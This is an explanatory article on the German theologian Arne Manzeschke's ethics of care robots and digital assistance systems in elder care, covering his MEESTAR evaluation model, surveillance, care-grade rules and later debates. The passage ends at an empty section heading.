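# Arne Manzeschke on robots and digital assistance in nursing and elder care

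## Manzeschke's work and the case for technology in elder care

Arne Manzeschke, born in Hamburg in 1962, is a German Protestant theologian and pastor who works on the ethics of technology in nursing and medicine. He is professor of anthropology (in the philosophical sense, the study of what human beings are) and ethics for the health professions at the Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg, a Protestant college in Nuremberg. Since about 2011 he has written and lectured on care robots and on networked devices meant to let old people live at home longer. He asks how care changes when machines do part of it, how much monitoring old people should have to accept in exchange for safety, and what a robot is to the person it serves.

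### Posts, texts and audiences

Manzeschke wrote about the church and hospitals before he turned to care technology. The earliest monograph in his list of writings, *Publikationen* (2020), is a study of the office of Protestant bishop in Bavaria between 1918 and 1933. He published a critique of economic thinking in the church in 2007 and co-edited a volume on the privatisation of hospitals in 2010. *Manzeschke, Arne 1962-*, an entry in the theological bibliographic database IxTheo, still lists his main research fields as globalisation, business ethics and health ethics. In 2011 he published a chapter on whether technical assistance and robotics dehumanise health care.

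That same year the Federal Ministry of Education and Research opened a funding programme for "age-appropriate assistance systems". Manzeschke led the ethical study that was to accompany the funded projects, from January to October 2012. He then headed a unit for ethics and anthropology in health care at the University of Munich, in an institute that brings together technology, theology and the natural sciences. His co-authors were Karsten Weber, who worked on the general study of technology in Cottbus, Elisabeth Rother of the Munich institute, and Heiner Fangerau, a professor of the history and ethics of medicine in Ulm. The four looked at the ministry's running projects, held expert interviews and focus groups, and published a summary in January 2013. In *Ergebnisse der Studie »Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme«*, Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013) offered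 developers, providers and users fifteen guidelines and a model for ethical evaluation called MEESTAR.

Manzeschke's *Ethische Herausforderungen technologischen Wandels* (2015) is the text of a lecture he gave in February 2015 at a Berlin conference of Protestant academies on service robots and avatars in health care. It briefly explains why technology enters care. A shorter version came out in 2014 in a periodical on ageing.

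By 2016 he held the Nuremberg chair. That June, he and the pastor Frank Kittelberger ran a two-day conference in Nuremberg, Evangelische Akademie Tutzing's *maschinengepflegt* (2016), roughly "nursed by machine". The organisers invited people affected by the subject, researchers, doubters and "enthusiasts for progress". Nurses could earn training credits, and church tax covered a considerable part of the cost. Manzeschke spoke on the ethics of helping, between human care and technical assistance. The programme also included a workshop about a robot seal named Emma. In October he gave a talk on technical assistance and good care in old age to senior students at the University of Munich.

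Manzeschke's later audiences included lawmakers and their advisers. His *Vorträge und Veranstaltungen* (2021), a list of talks, includes one at the German Ethics Council's annual conference in June 2017, on medical machines and care robots, and one before the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence in May 2019. In Vienna in February 2019, he gave care managers a talk whose title described "technical provision or human care" as a false choice. He returned to the Ethics Council on 26 June 2019 for a conference on care, robots and ethics, which drew more than 600 registrations according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2019). Twelve experts were invited to speak. Dabrock (2020), the council's chair, later reported that the council decided only after that day to write its own opinion on the subject.

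The 2019 talk is available as a transcript in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019) and as slides in Manzeschke's *Assistenz, Beziehung, Cooperation* (2019). The same year, Manzeschke and Rebecca Reichel published *Roboter in der Pflege* (2019), an essay on people, machines "and other helpful beings". At a Nuremberg conference in May 2025, Assadi, Manzeschke and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE*, presented a workshop tool that gets engineers to spell out the ideas about people and machines they bring to a design without noticing.

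### Assistance systems and three kinds of robot

The ministry's programme was previously called Ambient Assisted Living (AAL). Manzeschke notes that the term looks English but was coined for German speakers. He suspects that the modest success of the first AAL products in the early 2000s led the ministry to relaunch the field in 2011 under a German name, with more attention to the social side. The basic idea was still that sensors and computers in the home make up for failing memory, orientation, health or social contact, so that the person can go on living there.

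The simplest systems switch lights and heating, close windows or turn off an iron. More advanced ones use sensors and cameras to record and evaluate what an old person does at home, so they can raise an alarm after a fall. Still more complex systems monitor vital signs or even regulate vital functions. The most complex are robots for heavy work, such as turning a person in bed or getting them to the toilet. These robots were under development when Manzeschke wrote. The devices may be installed in the flat, worn on the body or implanted.

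Unlike a stairlift, these systems are networked. A full system would combine a person's habits, movements and purchases with medical data and current medication, and monitor all of it continuously. It would correct small deviations and, for large ones, alert neighbours, relatives and professional services in stages. Manzeschke said this full version was far from built, but thought that anyone judging the field had to keep it in mind. Because many users cannot operate complicated equipment, the devices have to run more or less by themselves. They recede into the background, and the user may lose track of everything they do.

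Robots are one part of this larger group, and the 2019 talk divides them into three kinds. It quotes the standard definition of an industrial robot as a freely reprogrammable manipulator with at least three independent axes, which moves materials or tools along programmed paths. Industrial robots replace human labour, as intended, wherever this is profitable and engineers can break the work into well-defined steps.

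Service robots work partly or fully on their own, outside manufacturing, to perform services for people's well-being. In the transcript, Manzeschke gives the robot vacuum cleaner and the milking machine as examples. These machines too do work that people used to do, but they also add comfort and make new things possible. They can clear up in a wrecked nuclear power station, where nobody wants to send a person. Small robots can also work where no human hand fits, such as by gradually drawing together a gullet that has not fully closed.

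Social robots are the hardest to define. The talk uses a definition from Duffy and colleagues, who describe a physical entity in a complex and changing social setting that is able enough to behave in ways that serve its own goals and those of the community. The slides show the humanoid Pepper, the robot dog Aibo and Paro, a furry robot seal for people with dementia. These robots are meant to provide comfort, therapy and company. Their shape matters a great deal because a body modelled on a person or an animal encourages people to relate to it as they would to a person or an animal. Manzeschke expects service and social robots to be the ones that matter for nursing. He said briefly that "we" do not actually want robots to replace staff in care, "but the fear is there all the same".

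The boundaries between the types are loose. A machine that lifts a patient is a service robot, but if it also talks and has a face, it offers social interaction as well. The typology is most useful for asking whether a machine takes over work that people do now or does something nobody did before.

### Why technology enters care

The first reason is demographic. Manzeschke and colleagues borrow the phrase "triple ageing" from social science: there are more old people, they make up a larger share of the population, and they live longer. Frailty increases with their number. Meanwhile, according to the 2015 lecture, there are fewer young people to pay contributions or work in care, and the gap was already noticeable.

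The need for care has grown since. BARMER's *Massiver Anstieg bei Zahl der Pflegebedürftigen* (2025), a health insurer's summary of its annual care report, puts the number of people in need of care in Germany at 3.0 million in 2015 and 5.7 million in 2023. The insurer attributes only 15 per cent of that rise to the ageing of society. Medizinischer Dienst Bund's *Report Pflegebedürftigkeit 2026* (2026), from the umbrella body of the services that assess care need, points mainly to the 2017 reform, which widened the legal definition of needing care. The umbrella body still expects longer lives and more chronic illness to raise the number further.

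"Fewer staff" is true only relative to the number of people who need care. According to *Die Pflege in Deutschland 2026* (2026), a set of figures from the German Society for Quality (DGQ), 1.75 million people work in nursing, twice as many as in 1999. The number of people in need of care grew by 150 per cent over the same period. That leaves about a fifth fewer workers for each person in need, though this is a rough measure because it counts workers, not the hours they work, and the definition of need changed during the period.

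A second reason is the move towards care at home. Most old people want to stay where they are, and residential care is expensive for them and for the public. German care insurance law accordingly gives home care priority over institutions and relies on relatives, neighbours and volunteers for much of it. By the DGQ's figures, 4.9 million of the 5.7 million people who need care live at home, and relatives alone look after more than 3 million of them. Manzeschke adds that social policy has changed since the UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, with self-determination and participation in society becoming guiding terms, first for disabled people and then for the old. But families often live too far away to help. Assistance systems are meant to make up for this by keeping relatives informed and calling a neighbour or nurse when needed.

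Public funding also favors technology, sometimes by accident. In the 2015 lecture, Manzeschke discussed the assessment then planned for care insurance, which would grade people's need by how independently they managed daily activities. "Independently" meant without help from another *person*, so somebody who managed with a device would count as independent. An insurer could therefore keep care grades low, and save money, by replacing human help with devices. Manzeschke called this conceivable and "morally hardly desirable", and presumed that nobody had intended it.

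After the five care grades came into force in 2017, the number of recipients grew substantially, so the new definition has not held need down across the system as a whole. The totals don't show whether devices lower the grades of individual people. There is still a motive to save, because care insurance spent more than it took in during 2024, according to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag.

Finally, Manzeschke mentions that targeted funding in this sector could stimulate the economy, and the ministry's programme was itself such funding. In these plans, old people are customers. The 2013 brochure was sober about this market, reporting that a parallel economic study had found potential users' reluctance to pay to be a considerable barrier, workable business models to be missing, and the insurance funds to be hesitant to promise anything. Nobody had yet shown that the systems save money. Fachinger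 and colleagues, who wrote the economic study, expected buyers to pay privately at first, which is hard to reconcile with Manzeschke's demand that everyone in need should have equal access.

Cordula Endter of the German Centre of Gerontology, who spoke just before Manzeschke in 2019, raised a sharper objection, criticising the belief in a "technological fix". Endter argued that technology needs a problem to solve, so the people who fund and build care robots describe old age as a deficit. They then automate what is easy to automate, often things that old people can still do perfectly well themselves, and the result is many prototypes and few products on the market. The objection doesn't make the staffing gap any smaller, but it does undermine the inference that robots will fill it. Manzeschke had never quite made that inference himself, and said in the lecture only that technical helpers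 "could" prove an important innovation.

### Judging the arrangement, and judging it in time

If the case for technology is conditional, particular uses have to be judged individually. Manzeschke judges the whole socio-technical arrangement, which includes the old person, relatives, neighbours, doctors and nurses in their various roles, together with the devices and the links between them. Someone who looked only at a device would miss differences in the arrangement around it. For example, the same motion sensor can alert a neighbour who has a key and likes to drop in, or it can send its signal to a distant control room while the neighbour stops coming.

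Manzeschke and colleagues also argue that assistance systems have two sets of users, old people and those who look after them, and that what relieves one may burden the other. The systems are used in a home, where people receive visitors and keep their memories, and it should not be treated merely as accommodation to be fitted out. Arrangements also change over time, so good assistance can become a burden even though the equipment is the same. When many people and machines act together, responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody seems to have any. Manzeschke and colleagues therefore insist that it must remain possible to name who is responsible for what.

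This way of judging gives no general verdict on technologies such as lifting robots or bed sensors, though a ministry or an insurer that must decide for thousands of households at once would like one. The fifteen guidelines partly meet that need, but they are very general. For example, systems should support self-determination, access should be free of discrimination, and users should be able to leave the contract.

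The task is made harder by a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and that Manzeschke cites in both the study and the lecture. While a technology is new, people can still shape it but can hardly foresee its effects. Once the effects are visible, the technology is so firmly established that changing it, let alone withdrawing it, is close to impossible. Manzeschke also cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who compared technical innovations to acts of legislation because they set a framework for many generations. On this view, even the choice of what to research is a moral decision, since money spent on one option cannot be spent on the others.

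Ethicists cannot approve a technology by assuming it is harmless or forbid it in advance because something might go wrong, so they have to work alongside its developers. Manzeschke has done this, and his list of talks includes ethics workshops held during two projects, one on a robotic household help in Stuttgart and the other KogniHome, a ministry-funded project in Bielefeld. According to the 2013 study, developers should also build systems *with* old people as well as for them.

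Early judgement has a weakness, because it relies largely on imagined uses, and the fully networked home that Manzeschke wants people to keep in mind may never arrive in that form. But waiting is riskier, both for Collingridge's reason and because, as the lecture adds, people get used to things. Their outrage gives way to curiosity and then to routine, and by then hardly anyone asks whether the habit is a good one. In 2019 Manzeschke thought care robotics had not yet become routine: "I believe we are still at the point where we can decide."

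## Human help, technical assistance and the work of carers

Manzeschke proposed a distinction between help and assistance in his talk at the Nuremberg conference on 23 June 2016, which survives as slides in note form. He defined help as one person lending abilities, resources or themselves to another's aims, and assistance as the technical simulation and replacement of help. Assistance keeps the function of help but leaves out the human encounter.

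In the same talk, Manzeschke conceded that technical assistance can be a relief because it involves no human contact, so he did not consider it worse than human help in every case.

### Three hard cases

An old man who is ashamed to have a nurse wash him might prefer a machine. By Manzeschke's definitions, the machine gives him assistance rather than help, because he gets clean without another person giving anything of themselves. It also spares him the encounter he wanted to avoid. *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), the German Ethics Council's opinion that followed the 2019 conference, reports that studies show people often welcome a carer's presence even while being washed. Others find it deeply disturbing and would find a machine a relief.

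The Council also cites a representative survey about a hypothetical robot that works well. Half of the respondents approved of such a robot helping someone to the toilet, 65 per cent approved of it helping someone get up after a fall, and three quarters approved of it reminding someone to eat, drink or take medicine. These are the views of the general public, and people who need such help every day may think differently. Still, it would be wrong to assume that everybody wants this help to come from a human.

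When a nurse uses a lifting aid to move a woman from her bed to a wheelchair, the woman gets both technical assistance and human help. The device does the lifting, while the nurse talks to her and notices if something hurts. The Council expects a lifting robot to leave carers more attention for this side of the work, but it also sees a possible loss, because nurses often calm people and win their trust through touch. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, robotics researchers whom the Council cites, argue that cleaning, lifting and carrying, the "dull and dirty" jobs usually earmarked for robots, are the ones in which carers and the people they look after come to trust each other. If they are right, a nurse who leaves the lifting to a machine loses part of that relationship.

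A video call from a daughter to her mother is mostly human help, because the daughter gives her time and attention and the technology transmits them. But she isn't physically present, and the Council warns that moving contact onto screens can cause people to lose closeness and become lonely. Whether a particular call does so depends on what it replaces. If the daughter lives at the other end of the country, she may call on days when her mother would otherwise have heard from nobody, but if she lives nearby, she may call instead of visiting.

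The definitions cover all three cases as long as one applies them to the parts of an arrangement and not to whole devices. The word "simulation" fits less well, because a robot that chats simulates a companion but a hoist only does the lifting.

### The Samaritan, care ethics and paternalism

Manzeschke's account of care starts from the body. He turns to the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a stranger, stops. On this reading, the man's bodily presence moves the Samaritan to help. This explains why a neighbour who finds an old woman on the floor does something different from a fall sensor that signals for help, even if both bring an ambulance equally fast: the sight of her affects the neighbour.

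The next day, however, the Samaritan gives an innkeeper two coins to look after the man, and travels on. Even this model helper, who began the care out of compassion, pays someone else to continue it. That arrangement is much closer to modern care than the scene at the roadside.

The account also draws on care ethics. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that theories of moral development had undervalued people, often women, who reason more from relationships and responsibilities than from abstract principles. The political scientist Joan Tronto later divided care into phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. The Council also relies on the last phase, arguing that carers need the reactions of the person they care for, as well as scientific evidence, to know whether their care is good. Machines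 can do some of the noticing and part of the work, but taking responsibility remains a human task.

Manzeschke worries that the word "help" can hide paternalism, where the helper decides what is good for the other person. His definition guards against this by tying help to the *other's* aims. A nurse who spoon-feeds a resident to save time is not helping in this sense. But this definition makes help good almost automatically, and it is unfair to compare an actual machine with that ideal when actual nurses are sometimes rushed or rough. The fair comparison is with the care the person would otherwise get.

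Disabled people have answered the same worry differently, with the idea of "personal assistance", a term that German social law also uses. The person who needs support takes the initiative and decides how other people provide it, and this control is what defines it as assistance. In Manzeschke's terms, a woman who directs her own paid assistants receives *help*, whereas the law calls it *assistance*. Because his distinction depends on whether another human being is present, it doesn't show whether she is in control.

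### The argument about wealth and lost ties

Manzeschke also argues that societies come to want assistance because of how they grew rich. They freed people from caring for one another to do productive work, and lost the ties that this caring maintained. They now pay for services and machines to rebuild those ties, so people are trying to repair the effects of pursuing efficiency by becoming more efficient.

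The first step is plausible but incomplete. When people, mostly women, moved from unpaid care into jobs, they earned money and produced things. Some of the resulting growth is an accounting effect, because national accounts leave out most unpaid care but count the same work once somebody earns a wage for it. There was also a gain unrelated to efficiency, because many of these women had never chosen to spend their lives looking after relatives.

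The claim that the ties have gone is too strong. The Council reports that Germany had four to five million family carers in 2017, compared with 1.15 million staff in care services. It adds that relatives often find the work a heavy burden on their time, bodies and minds. This supports a weaker claim, that families still care for each other but have less time and strength to do so.

Paid care has grown. Elder care had 44 per cent more full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 than in 2012, while the population grew by 5 per cent, according to figures from a hospital staffing congress reported in das krankenhaus (2024). But the number of people in need of care rose as well, so the growth doesn't prove that paid staff replaced missing relatives. There is even less evidence that machines did. The German state has funded much development, including an innovation centre for nursing and four centres that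 test technology in practice, but according to the Council, only a few of the publicly funded technologies had reached the market by 2020.

The argument also has an internal difficulty. If assistance, as Manzeschke defines it, leaves out the human encounter, machines cannot rebuild ties. They can only do some of what people with such ties used to do for each other. Paid carers can form new ties, and it matters who they are. Stephen Milford, a theologian and medical ethicist at the University of Basel, told Reinboth (2026), in *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* ("Care robots will dehumanise us"), that the most intimate care mostly falls to people from abroad who cannot get better jobs. So far, rich societies have passed care on to poorer people far more than to robots.

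### The interview of 2024

Eight years after the Nuremberg talk, Manzeschke argued with people who wanted no technology in care. He gave an interview to IMABE, a bioethics institute in Vienna backed by the Austrian bishops, ahead of its symposium on 8 November 2024. The Catholic news agency Kathpress summarised the interview in *Pflege der Zukunft braucht "intelligenten Mix aus Mensch und Technik"* on katholisch.at.

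In the summary, Manzeschke complains of "much reticence and ignorance" about technology in the care sector. Given the shortage of staff and the growing need for care, he calls it an illusion to think that care can do without technology because it is about people. He says carers should judge realistically what they can manage, accept that technology will be indispensable, and help develop it. Intelligent beds and transport systems already make the working day easier. He wants care organised so "that people have time" to attend to those who need them.

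According to katholisch.at's *Mensch und Maschine*, Manzeschke said at the symposium that robots made sense for cleaning, moving laundry and logistics, "but not in the area of interpersonal care". He also called "intellectual inertia" about the ethical questions a great danger.

Manzeschke sounded more impatient in 2024 than in 2016, and now it was carers he was impatient with. In 2016 he was mainly concerned with what assistance leaves out. By 2024 he took it for granted that care needs machines, and he wanted carers to have a say in them. He still thought that attention to another person was the part of care to protect. But he now excluded robots from interpersonal care altogether, without the concession he had made in 2016 for the man who is ashamed to have a nurse wash him. He may not have changed his mind, since news summaries drop qualifications.

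In the interview, Manzeschke also argues that looking after someone teaches people what it means to be there for another person and to take responsibility, which enables them to form lasting relationships. If carers neglected this task, he says, society could in the long run lose empathy and the ability to hold out "when it gets strenuous".

Manzeschke points to numerous studies showing that human attention matters for healing. He offers no comparable evidence for the loss of empathy, and it would be hard to get, since the effect would take decades to appear and could have many other causes. Exhaustion also reduces empathy. The Council notes that overburdened relatives can lose control and react badly to the person they look after. A son who slept through the night because a sensor monitored his father may well be kinder to him the next morning. The risk Manzeschke describes seems real to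 the extent that machines replace human contact, and much smaller where they take over laundry or the night watch.

### What robots could do by 2026

Manzeschke said in the interview that no robot could take on complex nursing tasks, and that no system managed to work with its hands and respond with empathy at the same time. He also did not expect humanoid robots in the near future.

Two years later, German hospital projects still mostly involve fetching and carrying. idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026) presents MuRoC, a project to build a service robot for ward logistics that can also interact with patients. Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Ludwigsburger Forscher entwickelt Roboter für Pflege in Krankenhäusern* (2026) describes a voice-controlled "cobot" that would bring nurses material and save them walking. RTL's *Haralds Kuschelfreund ist die KI* (2026) shows a Hamburg nursing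 home trying out Moflin, a furry robot pet that reacts to voices and touch and provides company rather than nursing care.

Manzeschke's forecast about humanoids has held up less well. Humanoids exist, and videos from China show them doing spectacular things, but none is yet fit for everyday use. Alexander König, a professor of robotics at the Technical University of Munich, does not expect the big breakthrough before 2036, according to ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026). ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer. In Japan, developers want AIREC, a prototype AI-driven robot, to change nappies as well, which would be bodily care in the full sense.

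According to the Council, one reason for the slow progress is that engineers build machines to repeat identical events exactly, so they need tasks they can separate from the situation. Nurses wash people every day, but something unexpected may happen during any wash. The Council acknowledged that artificial intelligence could partly change this. Robots that learn do not need a programmer to foresee everything that might happen.

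Researchers at the Vienna University of Technology put more of the blame on design. Laura Vogel, a doctoral researcher there, says in OTS (2026), a press release, that developers "massively" underestimate how complex care is. Her colleague Reinhard Kletter, who has seen many robot prototypes come and go, adds that technology often looks great on paper, but the effort is wasted if it doesn't suit the daily demands and values of care.

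Manzeschke's claim about complex nursing still holds for what robots do on wards and in homes, but it is a poor basis for a lasting limit on their use. If clumsiness were the only reason to keep robots out of intimate care, that reason would disappear once they improved.

### Where the saved time goes

The hope that machines will give carers more time for people is central to the 2024 interview, but several speakers at the same symposium doubted it. Mona Dür, who heads an Austrian association for occupational science, said that no study had shown artificial intelligence leaving more time for patients, and that overworked staff were more likely to hope it would let them finish their shift on time. Giovanni Rubeis, an ethicist in Krems, feared that hospitals would use the time to push more patients through. In IMABE's *Mensch und KI* (2025), the volume of symposium papers, the editor Susanne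 Kummer asks whether the time will go to patients or to more "efficiency".

Suppose a nurse has a shift of 480 minutes and ten residents, and spends 80 minutes fetching things. That leaves 40 minutes for each resident. A robot that halves the fetching time raises this to 44 minutes. If the home then gives the nurse an eleventh resident, each resident gets 40 minutes again, even though the robot has worked as promised.

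The figures are invented, but the Council described the same mechanism in 2020, when it warned that nurses might have to take on additional tasks elsewhere instead of gaining time for individual care. Robots also take time, because homes have to maintain, check and update them, and staff have to learn to use them.

Evidence from practice is scarce. Hergesell, Maibaum and Meister found in *Genese und Folgen der Pflegerobotik* (2020) that research on the effects of care robots still lacked results beyond single case studies. Other material mostly describes aims. Participants in a workshop documented by the HSZG, a university of applied sciences in Zittau and Görlitz, wanted robots to take on heavy routine work, cleaning and meals to free resources for human attention, but they did not show that robots had freed such resources anywhere.

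Dür's remark was about artificial intelligence in general, and a lack of studies doesn't prove that the time never reaches patients. A transport robot very probably saves a nurse some walking. Whether a resident notices depends on staffing levels, which managers, insurers and lawmakers decide. Manzeschke allows for this by asking people to *organise* care so that there is time. The Council similarly says that paying for robots must not mean cutting funds elsewhere in care or giving up on better conditions for staff.

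### Carers, intimate care and who decides

In a study that the Council cites, nurses saw technology as a support in physically heavy work and record-keeping, but were critical of it in the social and emotional part of their job. Many fear that their profession will become less about relationships. The Council therefore wants nurses and the people they look after to take part in developing robots, and managers to pay attention to nurses' practical experience before buying robots. Participants in the HSZG workshop added that trust in a machine depends heavily on how well people are introduced to it.

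In general, the Council holds that robots should complement human care and never replace it. It avoids the term "nursing robot" so that readers don't think robots could be the equals of nurses. For a particular task, carer and patient should decide together whether to use a robot, and the patient makes the final decision.

The Council is less consistent on whether the practical and human sides of care can be separated. It suggests that a machine can improve a relationship by taking over an intimate task, because the person receiving care can then choose how close the carer comes. Later in the opinion, it says that washing and feeding are separable from empathic attention only in theory. Each view may be true for some people, which would be a good reason to let people choose. But the Council also recommends guidelines that keep some areas of care free of robots, which would limit that choice.

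Milford would limit it much further. He doesn't mind robots carrying samples or clearing away dishes, but he says no robot should ever clean a person who has lost control of bladder or bowels. He objects to a division of labour in which robots do the "ugly part" of care and people the "nice part". He knows that many people, himself included, find it embarrassing when somebody else wipes them. He answers that people should practise being vulnerable in front of others and helping others who are vulnerable.

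This goes beyond Manzeschke, who in 2016 accepted that avoiding human contact can be a relief. It also involves the paternalism he warned of. When Reinboth asked what entitled him to tell people what they should want, Milford pointed to seat belts and speed limits, which also restrict people for the good of society. But a seat belt protects the wearer from injury with little inconvenience, and a speed limit protects other people. Making an unwilling person accept a stranger's hands on their body is a far greater imposition, and the benefit is much less certain. Milford says his conviction, which he admits is unscientific, goes back to a serious illness during which his wife looked after him. He was cared for by someone he loves, and many people in nursing homes have nobody like that to wash them.

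His argument is stronger when it concerns the effects of a general practice. If homes routinely left incontinence care to machines, a resident who wanted a person might no longer find one, and staff might come to see such work as beneath them. Guaranteeing a human carer to everyone who asks for one could address that concern without forbidding the machine to those who prefer it.

Such a guarantee needs staff, and the headline of König's interview raises the possibility that one day the choice will be "robots or no care at all". For a woman who would otherwise lie in a wet bed until morning, a machine that changed the sheets and washed her would be a clear improvement, even if she would prefer a nurse.

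## Dependence, self-determination and surveillance

A woman who accepts a machine because no nurse is available also accepts that it records data about her. To change wet sheets at night, a robot needs a signal that they are wet, and that signal can also be sent to a care service or a daughter. People who rely on such systems therefore depend on both the equipment and whoever reads the data.

### From the room into the body

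Manzeschke grades devices by how close they come to the person and what they do there. Devices in the room track movement, devices on the body record vital signs such as the pulse, and devices in the body steer vital processes, as a pacemaker does. He argues in the 2015 lecture that the deeper technology reaches into someone's life, the more it raises "serious moral questions". He takes the phrase from the philosopher Gernot Böhme, who meant questions whose answers decide what kind of people we are and what society we live in.

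This order is a good guide to a device's power over the body, because a motion sensor can only report while an implant acts, but it is a poor guide to surveillance. A bedroom camera shows almost everything without touching the person, while a simple pacemaker keeps the heart in rhythm without revealing how its owner spends the day.

For surveillance, the combination of data matters more than any single sensor. Suppose a motion sensor records that a woman got up four times last night. This means little by itself, but someone who also has her medication list, her shopping data and last month's records can check whether she takes a water tablet, how much wine she buys and whether the restless nights are new. A doctor could use this to catch a bladder infection early, but her son could also use it to decide that she should no longer live alone.

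Manzeschke (2017), in *Medizinmaschinen und Pflegeroboter*, a set of slides for the German Ethics Council, describes such linked areas as a powerful "complex of knowledge and control" based on big data. The combined record helps whoever holds it to watch her, predict what she will do and intervene.

Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013), in *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme*, ask developers to prepare any data that leave the home so that nobody can learn more by linking them. They also want alarms to be anonymous wherever possible. Both requests are hard to meet, because a full assistance system works by linking data and responders need to know which home an alarm came from. Their guideline on data protection is easier to follow, and it also covers nurses' data, since a sensor in the hall records when they come and go. But it deals with unauthorised access, and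 some old people may mind most what their own children are allowed to see.

### Problems for the person and for society

Another set of Manzeschke's slides includes a table that lists, for each value, a problem for the individual and a problem for society. The entries are catchwords, which the 2013 study partly explains.

The individual's problem under safety is a "caring siege" (*fürsorgliche Belagerung*), a phrase Germans know as the title of Heinrich Böll's 1979 novel about a family living under police protection. For example, a system might raise an alarm whenever a man is still up after two in the morning. He has always kept late hours, but after a few worried calls from his daughter he starts going to bed at midnight, though nobody ordered him to. Manzeschke and colleagues warn that people may adapt to technical routines and measured values in this way. They want decisions to follow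 the user's condition and wishes, even when a reading falls outside the normal range.

The corresponding problem for society is that it could become a society of control. If most old people had sensors at home, someone who refused them might look reckless. The 2015 lecture warns that assistance systems could help subject people to a regime of safety and control.

But safety can also give people freedom. Somebody who once lay on the kitchen floor for hours may be afraid to take a bath, and an alarm she trusts could ease that fear. According to the study, a system can also make people feel safer without making them any safer. People who rely on it may also lose abilities they need to live alone.

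Manzeschke understands privacy as a space that others do not observe or regulate, and as a right to withdraw from observation. People who rely on sensors to stay at home give up some of this privacy. According to the study, this also restricts their self-determination, but they can still have more of it at home than in a nursing home. A visiting nurse also sees a good deal, but not around the clock.

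The exchange is fair only if the person has agreed to it, but some people take an interest in assistance systems only once they urgently need help, when dementia may already prevent them from understanding what they are agreeing to. They could give better consent years earlier, but they would not yet have a medical need that obliges an insurer to pay. In the lecture, Manzeschke also asks whether society can still have any privacy when so much of life leaves digital traces.

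Under self-determination, the table pairs a claim to care with a compulsion to be autonomous. Treating someone as self-determined can conflict with their claim to care. If a man in the early stages of dementia says he is eating well, a care service that takes his word for it may leave him hungry. Manzeschke and colleagues warn that self-determination must not become an excuse for ignoring need.

Compulsion arises when everyone expects old people to manage alone because the devices exist. According to the study, helping old people take part in social life must likewise not turn into an expectation that they do, and systems should leave room for those who want to slow down.

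### Care grades

Care assessments can also create pressure to be autonomous. The planned assessment counted anyone who managed with aids as independent, so Manzeschke feared that insurers could save money by replacing human help with devices.

The rules in force since January 2017 do count aids in this way. Kehl (2018), who works at the office that assesses technology for the Bundestag, confirms this from the assessors' guidelines in *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* and repeats Manzeschke's warning. Before 2017, assessors estimated how many minutes of help a person needed. Now they give points for lost independence in several areas of life, then weight and add them to get a score out of 100. Self-care makes up 40 of those points. Grade 1 starts at 12.5 points, grade 2 at 27 and grade 5, the highest, at 90.

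A man might have 9 raw points for self-care, 3 of them because somebody has to shower him. Under the care insurance law, these convert to 20 weighted points, and 12.5 points from other areas bring his total to 32.5, which is grade 2. If he gets a robotic shower that he can use entirely alone, his raw points fall to 6, which convert to only 10 weighted points. His total drops to 22.5, which is grade 1, and he loses the monthly care allowance, which starts at grade 2. If he had been passing the allowance on to his daughter, she would no longer receive it, although he would still need her help with everything else.

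The man is invented, but his example uses the real conversion and thresholds. The new definition is not solely to blame, since a device that made a helper unnecessary would have reduced the minutes of help under the old rules too. It is also reasonable to count aids, because a woman who gets about with a walking frame needs less help than one who cannot get about at all. But the score does not measure the company that came with the help.

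Manzeschke was right about the rule, but there is no evidence yet that it has had the consequence he feared. When Kehl wrote in 2018, too few care robots were in use to lower many people's grades. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without such devices, looking at their grades and how many hours of human help they receive.

### How MEESTAR works

Manzeschke and colleagues developed MEESTAR ("model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements") to find problems of this kind before a system is in use. Ideally, the partners in a development project discuss one such arrangement in a workshop, built around a particular person's need for help.

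The group goes through seven dimensions: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-conception (how people see themselves, for instance as old or ill). It looks at each one from the perspective of the individual, of organisations such as a care service, and of society. It assigns a level to each of the 21 combinations.

| Level | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
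| I | Harmless | None |
| II | Ethically sensitive, but manageable in practice | Measures such as information, an off switch or data protection |
| III | Extremely sensitive | Constant attention, or no introduction for now |
| IV | Unacceptable | Do not use the system |

The levels come from a scale for judging gene and cell therapy. Participants in the study's focus groups always used levels II to IV as well as level I, and Manzeschke and colleagues think a real system is unlikely to get level I throughout. They also rarely expect one overall grade, since a system that scores well on care may do badly on privacy. The group's task is to find such conflicts.

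The scale has no level for "good". Manzeschke and colleagues start from a minimum requirement that assistance systems should do little or no harm, and they do not want benefits to cancel out harms on the scale. Some harm may be acceptable for a greater benefit, but only if the people affected agree.

Participants also do not compare the case with a hypothetical alternative. This keeps them from excusing a bad system by imagining something worse, but it also leaves out the care the person would otherwise get. A robotic shower might reach level III on safety, but so might a shower with a hurried nurse on a wet bathroom floor. A group could partly solve this by also grading the person's current care.

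The fifteen guidelines that accompany MEESTAR are more like a checklist for developers and providers. Besides the demands on access, privacy and contracts, they call for:

- a separate review before anyone uses a system on people with cognitive impairments, taking account of what they would presumably want
- safety even when the technology fails, and clear rules on liability
- full information before users consent, and a trial period before they commit themselves
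- simple operation, and regular training for everyone involved
- varied images of old age, without stigma or hidden norms
- support for social life that does not push out friendships

They can be difficult to apply together. For example, users should in principle be able to switch a system off, but the study also considers designs that people with dementia cannot interfere with. It proposes a system that takes over more in stages as the user's abilities decline, which means somebody has to keep checking which stage is right.

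### The robotic shower

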